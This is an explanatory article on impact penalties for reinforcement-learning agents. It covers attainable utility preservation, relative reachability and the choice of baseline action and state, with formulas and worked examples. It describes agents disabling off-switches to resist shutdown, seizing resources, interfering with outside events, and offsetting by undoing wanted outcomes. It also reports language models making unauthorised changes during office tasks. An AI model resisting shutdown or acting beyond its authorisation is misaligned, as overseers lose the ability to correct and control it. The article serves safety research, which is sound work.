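# Choosing the baseline action in impact penalties, and whether an arbitrary choice is safe

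## What an impact penalty is and why it needs a baseline

An impact penalty is an amount that designers subtract from an AI agent's reward in proportion to how much the agent changes the world around it. It is used in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. The penalty is meant to keep the agent from doing damage that nobody thought to forbid. Measuring change requires a point of comparison, so every impact penalty needs a baseline that counts as zero impact. The baseline is usually what would happen if the agent did nothing. Most of the research dates from 2016 to 2023 and consists of theory and experiments in gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds divided into squares. Work published in 2025 still uses the same formulas.

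### Damage that the reward leaves out

A reward function is the rule that gives an agent its points, and it covers only what its author put into it. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) illustrates the problem with a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room. A vase of water stands in its path. Going round the vase takes longer and earns nothing extra, so the robot will probably knock it over. This can happen even when the learning works perfectly, because the reward function has no term for the vase.

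The designers could add a rule about vases, but it wouldn't cover anything else in the room. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) mentions furniture that the robot might scratch and people it might bump into. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) adds an agent that needlessly deletes files while removing a computer virus. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) describes a robot that kicks a credit card under the fridge while crossing a room, which is a good example because hardly any designer would have written a rule about it.

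*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes reward design as a game of several rounds, in which the designers supply a reward function, the agent optimises it, and the designers see what went wrong and supply a better one. A better reward function can redirect a factory robot that has gone to the wrong place, but it doesn't help if the robot has already smashed the expensive machine it would now be told to use.

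Real AI systems also cause side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of eleven language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. In a typical task, a model asked to reply to a customer's email about an outage might also comment on a linked internal ticket. Models made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of all runs. The share was 12.8% among runs that met the user's goal, but that figure includes ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question and the scoring counts the goal as met whatever the model does. On clear requests, the share was 4.1%. The test required a list of authorised changes for each task. Impact penalties are meant to limit side effects without such lists.

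### Penalising change in general

Amodei and colleagues suggested penalising change to the environment as such, with what they called an impact regularizer, or giving the agent a limited budget of impact. Either approach is appealing because one rule might work for many tasks. Knocking over furniture, for example, is a bad idea in most of them.

An impact penalty discourages irreversible changes without forbidding them, because some tasks require them. Krakovna and colleagues compare the vase with an omelette. The robot can cross the room without breaking the vase, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. A ban on irreversible change would rule out the omelette no matter how large the reward for it. With a penalty, the designers can choose a penalty weight, λ, so that the penalty outweighs the few seconds saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

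An impact penalty needs a baseline because calling an action low-impact means that the world would have been much the same without it. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) points out that the agent therefore needs a default world to compare with. Work that doesn't use a penalty can also need a baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) separates harmful AI behaviour from merely imperfect behaviour, using the value of a world in which nobody deploys the agent as the threshold.

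Krakovna and colleagues split an impact penalty into two choices. The baseline is what the designers compare the agent's results with, and the deviation measure is how they turn the difference into a number. If s is the state of the world that the agent has brought about and s′ is the baseline state, the agent receives

reward − λ · d(s; s′)

where d is the deviation measure. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) treats the choice of λ as a separate design problem alongside these two.

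Separating the baseline from the deviation measure d helps with diagnosis, because either one can be at fault. Naiff and Goel relay a case where no baseline would help. An AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. If d adds up the mass displaced, killing every human being counts as trivial by comparison. Every action rearranges vast numbers of atoms, so a usable measure has to pick out the changes that people care about.

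### States, actions and Q-values

The two main deviation measures in this literature are based on what the agent could still do after its action, not on counts of atoms or objects.

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process. At each time step the world is in some state s, which describes everything the model represents about the situation. The agent takes an action a and receives a reward R(s, a), and the world moves to a new state, possibly with some randomness. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so a reward of 1 that arrives k steps from now is worth γᵏ now.

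A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible from then on. Suppose a robot is one move away from its charger, and a goal gives a one-time reward of 1 for docking. With γ = 0.9, docking immediately has a Q-value of 1, while doing nothing for one step has a Q-value of 0.9 because the robot docks one step later.

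The robot doesn't need to have this goal or ever dock. The Q-value measures how well the robot could do at the goal from here if it tried, which Turner and colleagues call attainable utility. An agent can learn Q-values from experience through Q-learning. After each move, it adds the reward it just received to γ times the best Q-value available in the new state, then shifts its old estimate towards that sum.

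### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues built a penalty out of these quantities and called it attainable utility preservation, or AUP. Besides the agent's own reward function R, the designers supply a set of auxiliary goals. Each is a reward function with Q-values of its own, written Qᵢ. The agent then maximises this in place of R:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · ( Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| ) / ( Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅) )

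The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, an action in which the agent does nothing for one step. For each auxiliary goal, the difference Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) compares how well the agent could pursue that goal after taking a with how well it could pursue it after doing nothing. The vertical bars take the absolute value, so gains and losses both count, and the sum runs over all auxiliary goals. If a is the no-op, every difference is zero, so the penalty is zero.

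The sum in the denominator is the scale term. Reward functions have no natural unit, so without a correction, doubling all the auxiliary rewards would double the penalty. Dividing by the agent's total attainable utility after a pause turns the penalty into a proportion. Turner and colleagues also allow the penalty for some mild action to be used as the scale instead.

Suppose the robot by its charger again, but with a second auxiliary goal that pays 1, once, for picking up a vase that is also one move away. After a pause, each goal is worth 0.9, so the scale term is 1.8. If the robot instead smashes the vase without moving, the charger goal is still worth 0.9 but the vase goal is worth 0. The total difference from the values after a pause is 0.9, half of the scale term. With λ = 0.67, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, the robot loses about 0.34 of reward for smashing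 the vase.

The scale term also gives λ a definite meaning when the agent reaches its goal. In most of their gridworlds, the episode ends at the goal square and nothing is attainable afterward, so all the auxiliary Q-values drop to zero. The fraction is then exactly 1, and the agent receives 1 − λ for a goal worth 1. An agent with λ above 1 therefore never reaches the goal. A designer can start with an over-cautious agent and lower λ until it does something useful.

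The auxiliary goals need not be sensible. In the 2019 experiments, each goal gave every state of the gridworld a random reward between 0 and 1. The default was 30 goals, but five were enough. Turner and colleagues explain this by the overlap between goals. For example, a broken vase gets in the way of every goal that involves vases, and wrecked equipment gets in the way of everything one could make with it. If the agent can still pursue randomly drawn goals, it can probably still pursue the goal its designers should have written down. In one gridworld, an ordinary agent took the direct route and pushed a crate into a corner, where it was stuck for good. The AUP agent reached the same square without trapping the crate. These were toy worlds, and the planning agents had perfect models of them. Turner later reported that the method also works in larger environments based on Conway's Game of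 Life, a simulation in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

Penalising gains as well as losses discourages an agent from resisting shutdown, even though nobody minds an agent becoming better able to do the right thing. If the designers are about to switch the agent off, disabling the switch raises its attainable utility compared with doing nothing, because it can't achieve anything once it is off. A penalty on losses alone would not count that increase. In the gridworld that Turner and colleagues built to test this, the version of AUP that counted only decreases disabled the off-switch, and the version that counted all changes left it alone. Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising every increase also makes an agent slower to bring about changes that people want.

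### Relative reachability

The older of the two measures, relative reachability, comes from Krakovna and colleagues. It penalises the agent for making states of the world harder to get to. The reachability of a state x from a state s is γ raised to the number of steps that the quickest route takes (on average, where chance plays a part). It is 1 if the world is already in x and 0 if no route exists. Write it reach(s, x). The penalty for being in state s when the baseline state is s′ is then

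d(s; s′) = (1/N) · Σₓ max( reach(s′, x) − reach(s, x), 0 )

where N is the number of states and the sum runs over all of them. In words: for every possible state, check how much harder it is to reach from here than from the baseline, ignore any state that has become easier to reach, and take the average.

A simpler measure would check only whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues tested this too, and it fails because it doesn't distinguish between larger and smaller irreversible effects. The penalty reaches its maximum once the agent can't return to the baseline, so breaking a hundred vases gets the same penalty as breaking one. In their test, the agent had to push a box aside, either into a corner or to a spot from which it could still be moved. Neither push could be fully undone, so the simple measure penalized both equally, and the agent took the shorter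 route, which jammed the box in the corner. Relative reachability and attainable utility both led it to choose the better push with every baseline tested.

AUP is roughly equivalent to relative reachability if it has one auxiliary goal per state, worth 1 for being in that state, and counts only losses. In practice, relative reachability needs a value for every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues call intractable beyond gridworlds, while AUP needs only one Q-function per auxiliary goal. Later work combines features of both. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises the average drop in a set of Q-values, so it measures quantities similar to AUP's but ignores gains, as relative reachability does.

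### Baseline states, actions and policies

The word "baseline" means three different things in these papers. A baseline state is a condition of the world, the s′ in the formula above. It may be the world as it was when the agent was switched on, as it would be had the agent never acted, or as it would be had the agent paused just now. A baseline action, written b, is a single action whose consequences count as zero impact; in AUP it is ∅. A baseline policy is a rule for behaving over many steps, such as "always do nothing". Taking a baseline action in the current state produces a baseline state, and following a baseline policy produces a series of them. But choosing one of the three does not necessarily determine the others. For instance, Qᵢ(s, ∅) assumes that the agent pauses for one step and then pursues goal i as well as it can, rather than staying idle.

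Researchers also disagree on what doing nothing is. For Krakovna and colleagues, the no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one time step while the rest of the world carries on, so a ticking clock in the room keeps running. Marklund and colleagues don't treat doing nothing as an action. They use a separate set of transition probabilities to describe the world without the agent. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reuses AUP for an agent that sees only part of its surroundings. There, "inaction" is a symbol that appears only in the penalty, and the agent cannot choose it. By definition it leaves the world exactly as it was, so the clock would stop.

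Turner and colleagues assume that a no-op exists. This assumption does little harm in their gridworlds, where agents can move up, down, left or right, or do nothing. But the formula doesn't require ∅ to be idle. If another action b replaces ∅ in both places, the formula still gives a penalty, and that penalty is zero whenever the agent takes b, whatever b does to the world. Designers may need such a replacement, because a car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, and some environments have no idle action. They may then have to guess b or choose it at random, and it is unclear whether the penalty would still protect the vase.

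## How the baseline action changes the size of the penalty

With an action b in place of the no-op, the AUP penalty becomes

λ · ( Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, b)| ) / ( Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, b) )

Most of the baseline's effects on the penalty follow from this formula by simple algebra. For example, the baseline action b itself gets a penalty of zero, however harmful it is.

With the no-op as the baseline action, the robot by its charger loses about 0.34 of reward for smashing the vase. If the designers make smashing the vase the baseline action instead, the robot loses nothing for smashing it and 0.67 for pausing, because a robot that pauses could still pick up the vase.

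Turner and colleagues interpret the numerator as a distance. Each action is a point in a space with one dimension per auxiliary goal, and its coordinates are the utilities attainable after that action. The distance between two actions is the sum of their absolute differences along every dimension, called the L1 distance. Naiff and Goel write the whole AUP penalty as the L1 distance from the baseline action b, divided by the size of b's coordinates.

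The calculation doesn't depend on whether b is good, or even tolerable. Unlike the threshold that Marklund and colleagues use, distance from b doesn't separate beneficial outcomes from harmful ones, because an agent can move away from b by repairing something or by breaking something.

### Five actions and five baselines

An invented example shows how much the choice of b can matter. An agent must choose once between waiting, taking a small step left or right, smashing something in its way, and seizing resources that would help with almost any goal. Stepping left is harmless and gets part of the agent's job done. There are two auxiliary goals.

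| Action | Attainable utility, goal 1 | Attainable utility, goal 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| left | 10 | 9 | 1.2 |
| right | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| smash | 4 | 9 | 3 |
| seize | 18 | 18 | 5 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example omits the scale term and penalizes the agent 0.5 for each unit of distance from the baseline action. With waiting as the baseline, smashing is 6 units away on goal 1 and 1 unit away on goal 2, so its penalty is 3.5 and its total is 3 − 3.5 = −0.5. The total is 5 − 8 = −3 for seizing, 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7 for stepping left, and 0 for waiting, so the agent steps left.

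The next table gives the penalty for each action under each baseline, before multiplying by 0.5. The last row shows the action the agent chooses.

| Action taken | Baseline wait | Baseline left | Baseline right | Baseline smash | Baseline seize |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 16 |
| left | 1 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 17 |
| right | 1 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 17 |
| smash | 7 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 23 |
| seize | 16 | 17 | 17 | 23 | 0 |
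| **Agent's choice** | **left** | **left** | **left** | **smash** | **seize** |

Without a penalty, the agent would seize the resources because that earns the most. With a penalty, it steps left instead, whether the baseline action is waiting, stepping left or stepping right. The margin is small when the baseline is stepping right, with stepping left worth 0.2 and both smashing and stepping right worth 0.

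With smash as the baseline, the agent keeps the full reward of 3 for smashing, while the value of stepping left falls to −1.8 and the value of seizing falls to −6.5. Even this harmful baseline therefore prevents the agent from seizing. With seize as the baseline, the agent keeps the full reward of 5 for seizing and its next best option is worth −7.3, so it seizes, as it would have done with no penalty. This problem arises generally when the baseline favours the agent's own goal.

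The designers therefore need to pick a harmless action here, but which harmless one they pick hardly matters. If they picked one of the five actions at random, they would get a harmful baseline two times in five, though they could also average the penalty over several random picks.

The three harmless baselines all lead to a step left when the multiplier is between 0.45 and 0.6, but at 0.4 an agent with right as its baseline smashes, while the other two still step left. This matters less if the designers start with a large multiplier and lower it until the agent does something useful, as Turner and colleagues suggest. With wait as the baseline, the agent waits until the multiplier falls below 1.2 and then steps left. With right as the baseline, it steps right until the multiplier falls below 0.6 and then steps left. With left as the baseline, it steps left from the start. In all three cases,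 the designers can stop before the multiplier is low enough for the agent to smash anything. The procedure gives no protection when the baseline is smash or seize, because the agent does the harm even at the largest multiplier.

### What a large penalty weight guarantees

If λ is large enough, no reward makes up for the penalty of departing from b. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove this for a generalised form of AUP, in which the designers can choose a different baseline action for each state and use any numerical scores in place of Q-values. The required λ depends on the ratio of the extra reward each non-baseline action earns over the baseline to that action's penalty. Once λ reaches the largest such ratio across all states, the agent always takes the baseline action. The proof requires a finite number of states and actions, and a positive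 penalty for every action except the baseline. To conclude that the agent is safe, Overman and Bayati also assume that the baseline action does no harm.

In the five-action example, the threshold multiplier is 1.2 when the baseline is wait, 0.6 for right and 0.3 for left. It is about 0.09 for smash, because seize is the only action with a higher reward and it is 23 units away. It is zero for seize, because no action has a higher reward. The harmful baselines have lower thresholds because the harmful actions also have higher rewards.

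The agent in this proof weighs one action at a time. An AUP agent plans ahead, so it might accept a penalty now for the sake of reward later, but the conclusion still holds because future reward has a limit. If the reward per step lies between R_min and R_max, the agent can gain at most (R_max − R_min)/(1 − γ) by departing from b. Let δ be the smallest scaled penalty that isn't zero. Departing from b then costs at least λδ, unless the agent picks an action with a penalty of zero. A λ above

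(R_max − R_min) / ((1 − γ) · δ)

therefore restricts the agent to b and to actions that leave every auxiliary goal exactly as attainable as b does.

The guarantee does not cover those ties. If no auxiliary goal depends on the vase, smashing it may leave every attainable utility the same as b would, and then no λ is large enough to prevent it. The random goals that Turner and colleagues used make exact ties unlikely, because two actions that lead to different states will almost always differ in attainable utility for at least one goal.

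Apart from ties, a heavily penalised agent is as safe as one that repeatedly takes the baseline action b, because AUP compares the agent's action with b afresh at every step. One step to the left may be harmless, but a robot that always steps left may come to a staircase. The no-op works well as a baseline if it means that the agent is off for one time step, as Krakovna and colleagues interpret it. A heavily penalised agent would then behave like a machine that is switched off.

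The first theorems about AUP, from 2018, relied on inaction having a penalty of zero. One of them concerns an agent that, without a penalty, would rather do nothing than disable its off-switch or shut itself down. Adding the penalty doesn't change that preference, because the penalties for the other two actions can't be below zero. Another theorem shows that an agent won't resist shutdown if the scaled penalty for resisting exceeds what the agent could gain by staying on.

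Both arguments hold for any b, but they favour b over other actions, and b may not be idle. Suppose b is the action that disables the off-switch. The penalty for disabling it is then zero, so the second theorem no longer rules anything out. If shutdown is imminent, the agent is also penalised for allowing it, because shutdown would leave it with far less attainable utility than b would.

### Swapping one baseline for another

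Suppose the designers can't decide between two baseline actions, b and c. Write D(a, b) for the unscaled penalty on action a when the baseline is b. Because D is a distance, it obeys the triangle inequality: going from a to b by way of c is never shorter than going directly. So

D(a, b) ≤ D(a, c) + D(c, b)

and the same holds with b and c exchanged. Together the two inequalities give

|D(a, b) − D(a, c)| ≤ D(b, c)

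Swapping baseline b for c changes the unscaled penalty on any action by at most the distance between b and c. In the example, wait and right are 1 unit apart, so their columns in the table never differ by more than 1. The penalty for seizing, for instance, is 16 with one as the baseline and 17 with the other. Wait and smash are 7 units apart, and their columns differ by as much as 7.

The same bound applies to errors in learned Q-values. An agent that learns its Q-values has only estimates of how well it could do after b. If those estimates are off by a total of ε across the auxiliary goals, the errors change each unscaled penalty in that state by at most ε.

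Whether changing the baseline changes the agent's choice depends on how far the best action leads the runner-up. Replacing baseline b with c moves each penalty by at most D(b, c), so the gap between two actions can shift by at most 2D(b, c) times the multiplier. With left as the baseline, stepping left leads by 1.2. Wait is 1 unit from left, so switching the baseline to wait can shift the gap by at most 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the agent must still step left. Right is 2 units from left, which raises the limit to 2, so the bound no longer guarantees that choice. The agent also steps left in that case, but only because the actual shift is too small to erase the lead.

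Harmless actions tend to have similar attainable utilities when the agent can undo them. Suppose the environment is deterministic, the auxiliary rewards are never negative, and the agent can return to state s within k steps of taking b. Then Qᵢ(s, b) is at least γᵏ⁺¹ times the best value attainable from s, because the agent can return to s and pursue that value from there. If the agent can undo c as quickly, the attainable utilities after b and c differ by at most 1 − γᵏ⁺¹ times that value. With γ = 0.996, the default in the experiments of Turner and colleagues, this is about 0.8% for actions that take one step to undo and about 4% for actions that take ten.

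With γ = 0.9, the limit for a one-step reversal is 19%, so even ordinary moves can lead to very different attainable utilities. When Turner and colleagues varied γ, they found that at low values the agent received a substantial penalty just for moving, because its attainable utilities depended heavily on its immediate surroundings. In the gridworld with the crate, the best value was around 0.996. Values closer to 1 did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn its auxiliary Q-values.

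But a harmless action can also be far from the others. Suppose the example has a sixth action, in which the agent switches itself off, earning no reward and leaving both attainable utilities at 0. This action is a poor baseline. Smashing is 13 units away from it and stepping left is 19, because an agent that has wrecked something useful is closer to having no abilities. The agent switches itself off at a multiplier of 0.5 and smashes at 0.2. It never steps left at any multiplier, because smashing earns more reward and has a smaller penalty.

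The choice of b has different effects if the penalty counts only losses, as it does in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*. In the five-action example, seizing gets no penalty when losses are measured from wait, because it lowers neither attainable utility. If the baseline is smash, none of the five actions is penalized, because none leaves the agent less able to pursue either goal than smashing does. The agent then seizes the resources, which the smash baseline prevented when the penalty counted absolute changes.

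### How the baseline changes the scale term

The bound on swapping baselines applies before the division by the scale term, Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, b), which also changes with b. The more the agent could achieve after b, the larger this term is and the smaller the penalty for each unit of change. In the example, the scale term is 20 for wait, 19 for left and right, 13 for smash and 36 for seize. Waiting and seizing are 16 units apart whichever of them is the baseline, but the penalty is 0.8λ for seizing when the baseline is wait and 0.44λ for waiting when the baseline is seize.

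This puts a ceiling on the penalty when b is very powerful. If b leaves every auxiliary goal at least as attainable as any other action does, and no Q-value is negative, the penalty for a works out at

λ · (1 − Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, b))

With a strong baseline, the penalty can't exceed λ, even if a destroys everything that the auxiliary goals depend on. It can be larger with a weak baseline such as smash, where the penalty for seizing is 1.77λ. These differences don't change the agent's choices in the example. If λ is set to 10, the penalty is 0.5 per unit of distance when the baseline is wait, and under each of the five baselines the agent makes the same choice as it did without the scale term.

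If nothing is attainable after b, the scale term is zero and the penalty is undefined. This could easily happen in the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, for example if the goal square is directly above the agent and b is a move up, which would end the episode. It also happens if b switches the agent off. Turner and colleagues require the scale term to be positive, and they use the plain sum only for positive auxiliary rewards. Naiff and Goel take the absolute value of each Q-value in the denominator, which stops positive and negative values from cancelling but doesn't help when all of them are zero. A b that leaves very little attainable isn't much better, because dividing by a tiny number makes the penalty on almost every other action enormous.

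The scale term also depends on the auxiliary rewards' arbitrary zero point. Adding a constant to a reward function doesn't change the best way to pursue it, but it raises all the Q-values by the same amount. If every attainable utility in the example were 10 higher, the distances would stay the same, but the scale term for wait would rise from 20 to 40 and every penalty would halve. Turner and colleagues prove that this problem disappears if the designers use the penalty for some mild action as the scale, because the numerator and denominator are then both distances.

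However, dividing the penalty by a scale, the mild action's distance from the baseline, makes the choice among harmless baselines matter more. Let stepping right be the mild action, and set λ to 0.5. With wait as the baseline, stepping right is 1 unit away, so each unit of distance adds 0.5 to the penalty and the agent steps left as before. With left as the baseline, stepping right is 2 units away, so each unit adds only 0.25. Smashing then scores 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 and stepping left scores 1.2, so the agent smashes. With right as the baseline, the mild action is the baseline itself, so the scale is zero. Overman and Bayati omit the scale and adjust λ while the agent is running, raising it when an action does more harm than a set target and lowering it otherwise. Their method requires a measure of harm after each action, which AUP doesn't need.

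## Comparing with the start, with never acting, or with pausing now

Designers who choose the no-op as the baseline action still have to decide whether to compare the world with its starting state or with how it would be if the agent had stopped acting. If they choose the second, they also have to decide at what point the hypothetical agent stops. The same behaviour can incur no penalty under one baseline and a large one under another.

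### The three baseline states

Let s₀ be the state of the world when the agent starts, and sₜ the state after t steps. Write I(s) for the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step. In a world without chance, the three standard baselines are:

| Baseline | Baseline state at time t | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s₀ | the world as it was when the agent started |
| Inaction | I(I(…I(s₀)…)), with I applied t times | the world as it would be now had the agent never acted |
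| Stepwise inaction | I(sₜ₋₁) | the world as it would be now had the agent skipped its last action |

The agent pays λ · d(sₜ; s′ₜ) at each step, where s′ₜ is the baseline state from the table.

The starting-state baseline requires no prediction. The inaction baseline requires the agent to predict what would have happened if it had never acted, over a period that gets longer with every step. Stepwise inaction requires predicting only one idle step from the agent's previous state. If nothing changes by itself, I(s) = s and the inaction baseline is the starting state. The two differ only when something other than the agent is moving, such as a clock, a conveyor belt or a person.

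Turner and colleagues link each baseline to an assumption about why the world is worth preserving. The starting state is a sensible baseline if people have already arranged things as they want them, as in a tidy room. The inaction baseline makes sense if the processes running at the start will produce good results when left alone. Stepwise inaction makes sense if people and other processes keep adjusting to what the agent does, so that the world's current course is worth preserving.

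None of this makes the baseline a description of what ought to happen. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, answers a reader who raised this question by saying that the baseline describes what happens by default. Its purpose is to keep the agent from paying for effects it didn't cause. (Vika is Krakovna's username on the forum LessWrong.)

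### The starting state and interference

The starting-state baseline doesn't serve that purpose when the world changes on its own. Krakovna and colleagues built a gridworld called Sushi to show this. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right after every action the agent takes, and a hungry person at the end of the belt eats it. The agent earns its reward at a goal square, which it can reach in the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt.

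At the start, nobody has eaten the sushi. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains it, and goals that involve sushi become harder or impossible to achieve. A penalty measured from the starting state counts this as a loss, whoever caused it. The agent can avoid the loss by taking the dish off the belt before the person gets it. Krakovna and colleagues call it interference when an agent lowers its own penalty by stopping a change it didn't cause.

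With either inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the baseline as well as in reality, so the agent receives no penalty for letting that happen.

The starting state remains a reasonable baseline when the agent is the only source of change. Researchers have used it in work on safe exploration, where an agent learns to return to states like the one it started in.

### Comparing with an AI that never came on

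The inaction baseline goes back to Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, whose title page carries the date 2015. They were concerned with very powerful AI systems that have innocent goals, such as filtering spam from one email account. A powerful enough system could do that by shutting down the internet. In their proposal, the AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u measures success at the task, R measures impact, and μ plays the same role as the penalty weight λ. They put an upper limit on u but none on R, so that the AI can't justify a huge impact with a huge success.

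R compares the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted the AI staying off to be an event with a real probability, so they imagined sending the start signal along a wire that passes through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Let X be the event that the signal gets through, and ¬X the event that the gas blocks it. The AI has low impact if the world is likely to turn out much the same given X as given ¬X. The designers can make X almost certain without spoiling the comparison, because probabilities conditional on ¬X don't depend on how likely ¬X is.

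Using probabilities also keeps the AI from being penalized for accidents that nobody could foresee. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election. The voter gets apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but nobody could have predicted this, so it barely affects the AI's estimate of Alice's chances. A direct comparison of the two resulting worlds would count the change of government as the AI's impact.

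To calculate R, they suggest describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io. Let V_w be the list of values in world w. Then

R = max_w | P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X) |

which is the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any such list. A second version takes a large set of utility functions and checks how much X changes the expected value of each. This resembles AUP, except that Armstrong and Levinstein measure how well the world is expected to score on the goals, not how well the agent could achieve them.

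Never switching an AI on differs slightly from leaving it on but idle. If the start signal fails, people will notice and probably try again, so the AI may soon be running even in the world that was meant to be without it. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest that the AI could be made to ignore those later attempts. They would also seal it in a box, so that nobody can tell whether it is running and its mere existence makes no difference.

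A more serious difficulty with their baseline is that any useful work makes the world differ from one without the AI. News that the AI had done anything at all might spread and affect economic policy or the future of AI development. There may then be no value of μ at which the AI does something useful and still has a low impact.

Even if a safe range of μ exists, designers who start with a high μ and lower it could skip that range. In the five-action example with waiting as the baseline, the agent steps left while μ is between 0.3 and 1.2. Designers who cut μ from 1.3 to 0.2 in one go would see the agent switch from waiting to seizing the resources.

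One of their solutions is to choose a baseline that is deliberately false. In their example, an asteroid is heading for Earth and a laser could deflect it. A single low-impact AI wouldn't aim the laser, because saving the planet would have a very large impact. So the designers use two AIs and ask each for one of the laser's two coordinates. The first AI measures its impact only in worlds where the second is switched off. The laser misses in those worlds whatever the first AI does, so that AI can give the correct coordinate without a large penalty. The second AI likewise measures its impact only in worlds where the first is off, and the laser hits the asteroid. The method fails if the AIs can see each other, because each would have to act as if the other were off while watching it work.

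### The inaction baseline and offsetting

The inaction baseline creates a different problem by giving the agent a reason to undo something worthwhile it has done. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrate this with a conveyor belt carrying a vase that will break when it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The vase breaks in the baseline, where the agent never acted, so rescuing it creates a lasting departure from the baseline. The agent can end that departure by putting the vase back on the belt after collecting the reward. An agent that undoes its own effects in this way, including effects people wanted, is said to be offsetting.

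The agent can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt after rescuing it. Suppose, for example, that an auxiliary goal is worth 1 while the vase is whole and 0 once it is broken, that λ is 0.5, and that there is no scale term. The episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would break at step 5 if nobody intervened, but the agent takes it off the belt at step 2. If the agent leaves it off, the vase is whole in reality but broken in the baseline from step 5 onwards, so the penalty is 0.5 at each of the remaining 16 steps, for a total of 8. If the agent puts the vase back at step 3 and it breaks at step 7, the penalty applies only at steps 5 and 6, for a total of 1. The agent keeps the reward for the rescue in both cases.

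With the stepwise inaction baseline, the agent receives a penalty of 0.5 for the rescue, provided the penalty covers enough future steps to include the breakage. Leaving the vase alone after that adds no penalty, because the vase now stays safe if the agent does nothing. Putting it back on the belt would add another 0.5. The agent therefore receives one penalty for each effect, when it causes it, and gains nothing by reversing it.

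The starting-state baseline also avoids offsetting here, since the vase was whole at the start. But this works only because the task preserves the original state. If the task were to break something, this baseline would give the agent a reason to repair it afterwards, if possible.

### Testing each baseline with each deviation measure

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines with eight versions of the deviation measure. These included relative reachability, attainable utility and unreachability, a simpler measure of whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. The versions also differed in whether they discounted distant states and whether they counted only losses or all changes.

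The agents trained with Q-learning for 10,000 episodes. For each combination, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight penalty weights from 0.1 to 300 and kept the one with the best average result over 20 runs. Scores ranged from 0 for the unwanted behaviour to 1 for the best possible behaviour. Because they kept the best weight, a score of 0 means none of the eight weights solved the problem.

On Sushi, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. Both routes to the goal earn the same reward, so an unpenalised agent has no reason to prefer one and usually leaves the sushi alone. Even a tiny penalty is enough to determine which route an agent takes. With the inaction and stepwise inaction baselines, every measure scored close to 1.

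Unreachability didn't cause interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is always at its maximum. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a forum post on these experiments, equates this with a penalty for moving.

In the vase gridworld, all eight measures worked when the baseline was the starting state or stepwise inaction. With the inaction baseline, five of the eight led the agent to put the vase back. A sixth, the version of attainable utility that counts only losses, gave mixed results, which Krakovna and colleagues think came from trouble with learning.

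The other two measures, unreachability and relative reachability without discounting, avoided offsetting by ignoring changes that the agent can reverse. (Relative reachability avoided it only when it counted losses alone.) The agent can always put a rescued vase back on the belt, so these measures don't penalise the rescue, and the agent has no penalty to offset. Offsetting therefore requires both an inaction baseline and a deviation measure that penalises the effect in question. A designer could keep the inaction baseline and penalise only irreversible losses, but the penalty would then ignore every reversible change.

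Stepwise inaction doesn't repair a poor deviation measure either: unreachability failed the box test with all three baselines.

### Changing one part of AUP at a time

Turner and colleagues compared the baselines within AUP itself. Their ablation, a test that changes one part of a method at a time, used five gridworlds, each built around one possible failure:

- In Options, the agent can push a crate into a corner, where it gets stuck.
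- In Damage, a person paces back and forth across the agent's route, and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent can disable an off-switch. Otherwise, it shuts down after two steps and never reaches its goal.
- In Offset, the agent can rescue a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back.
- In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent can block it.

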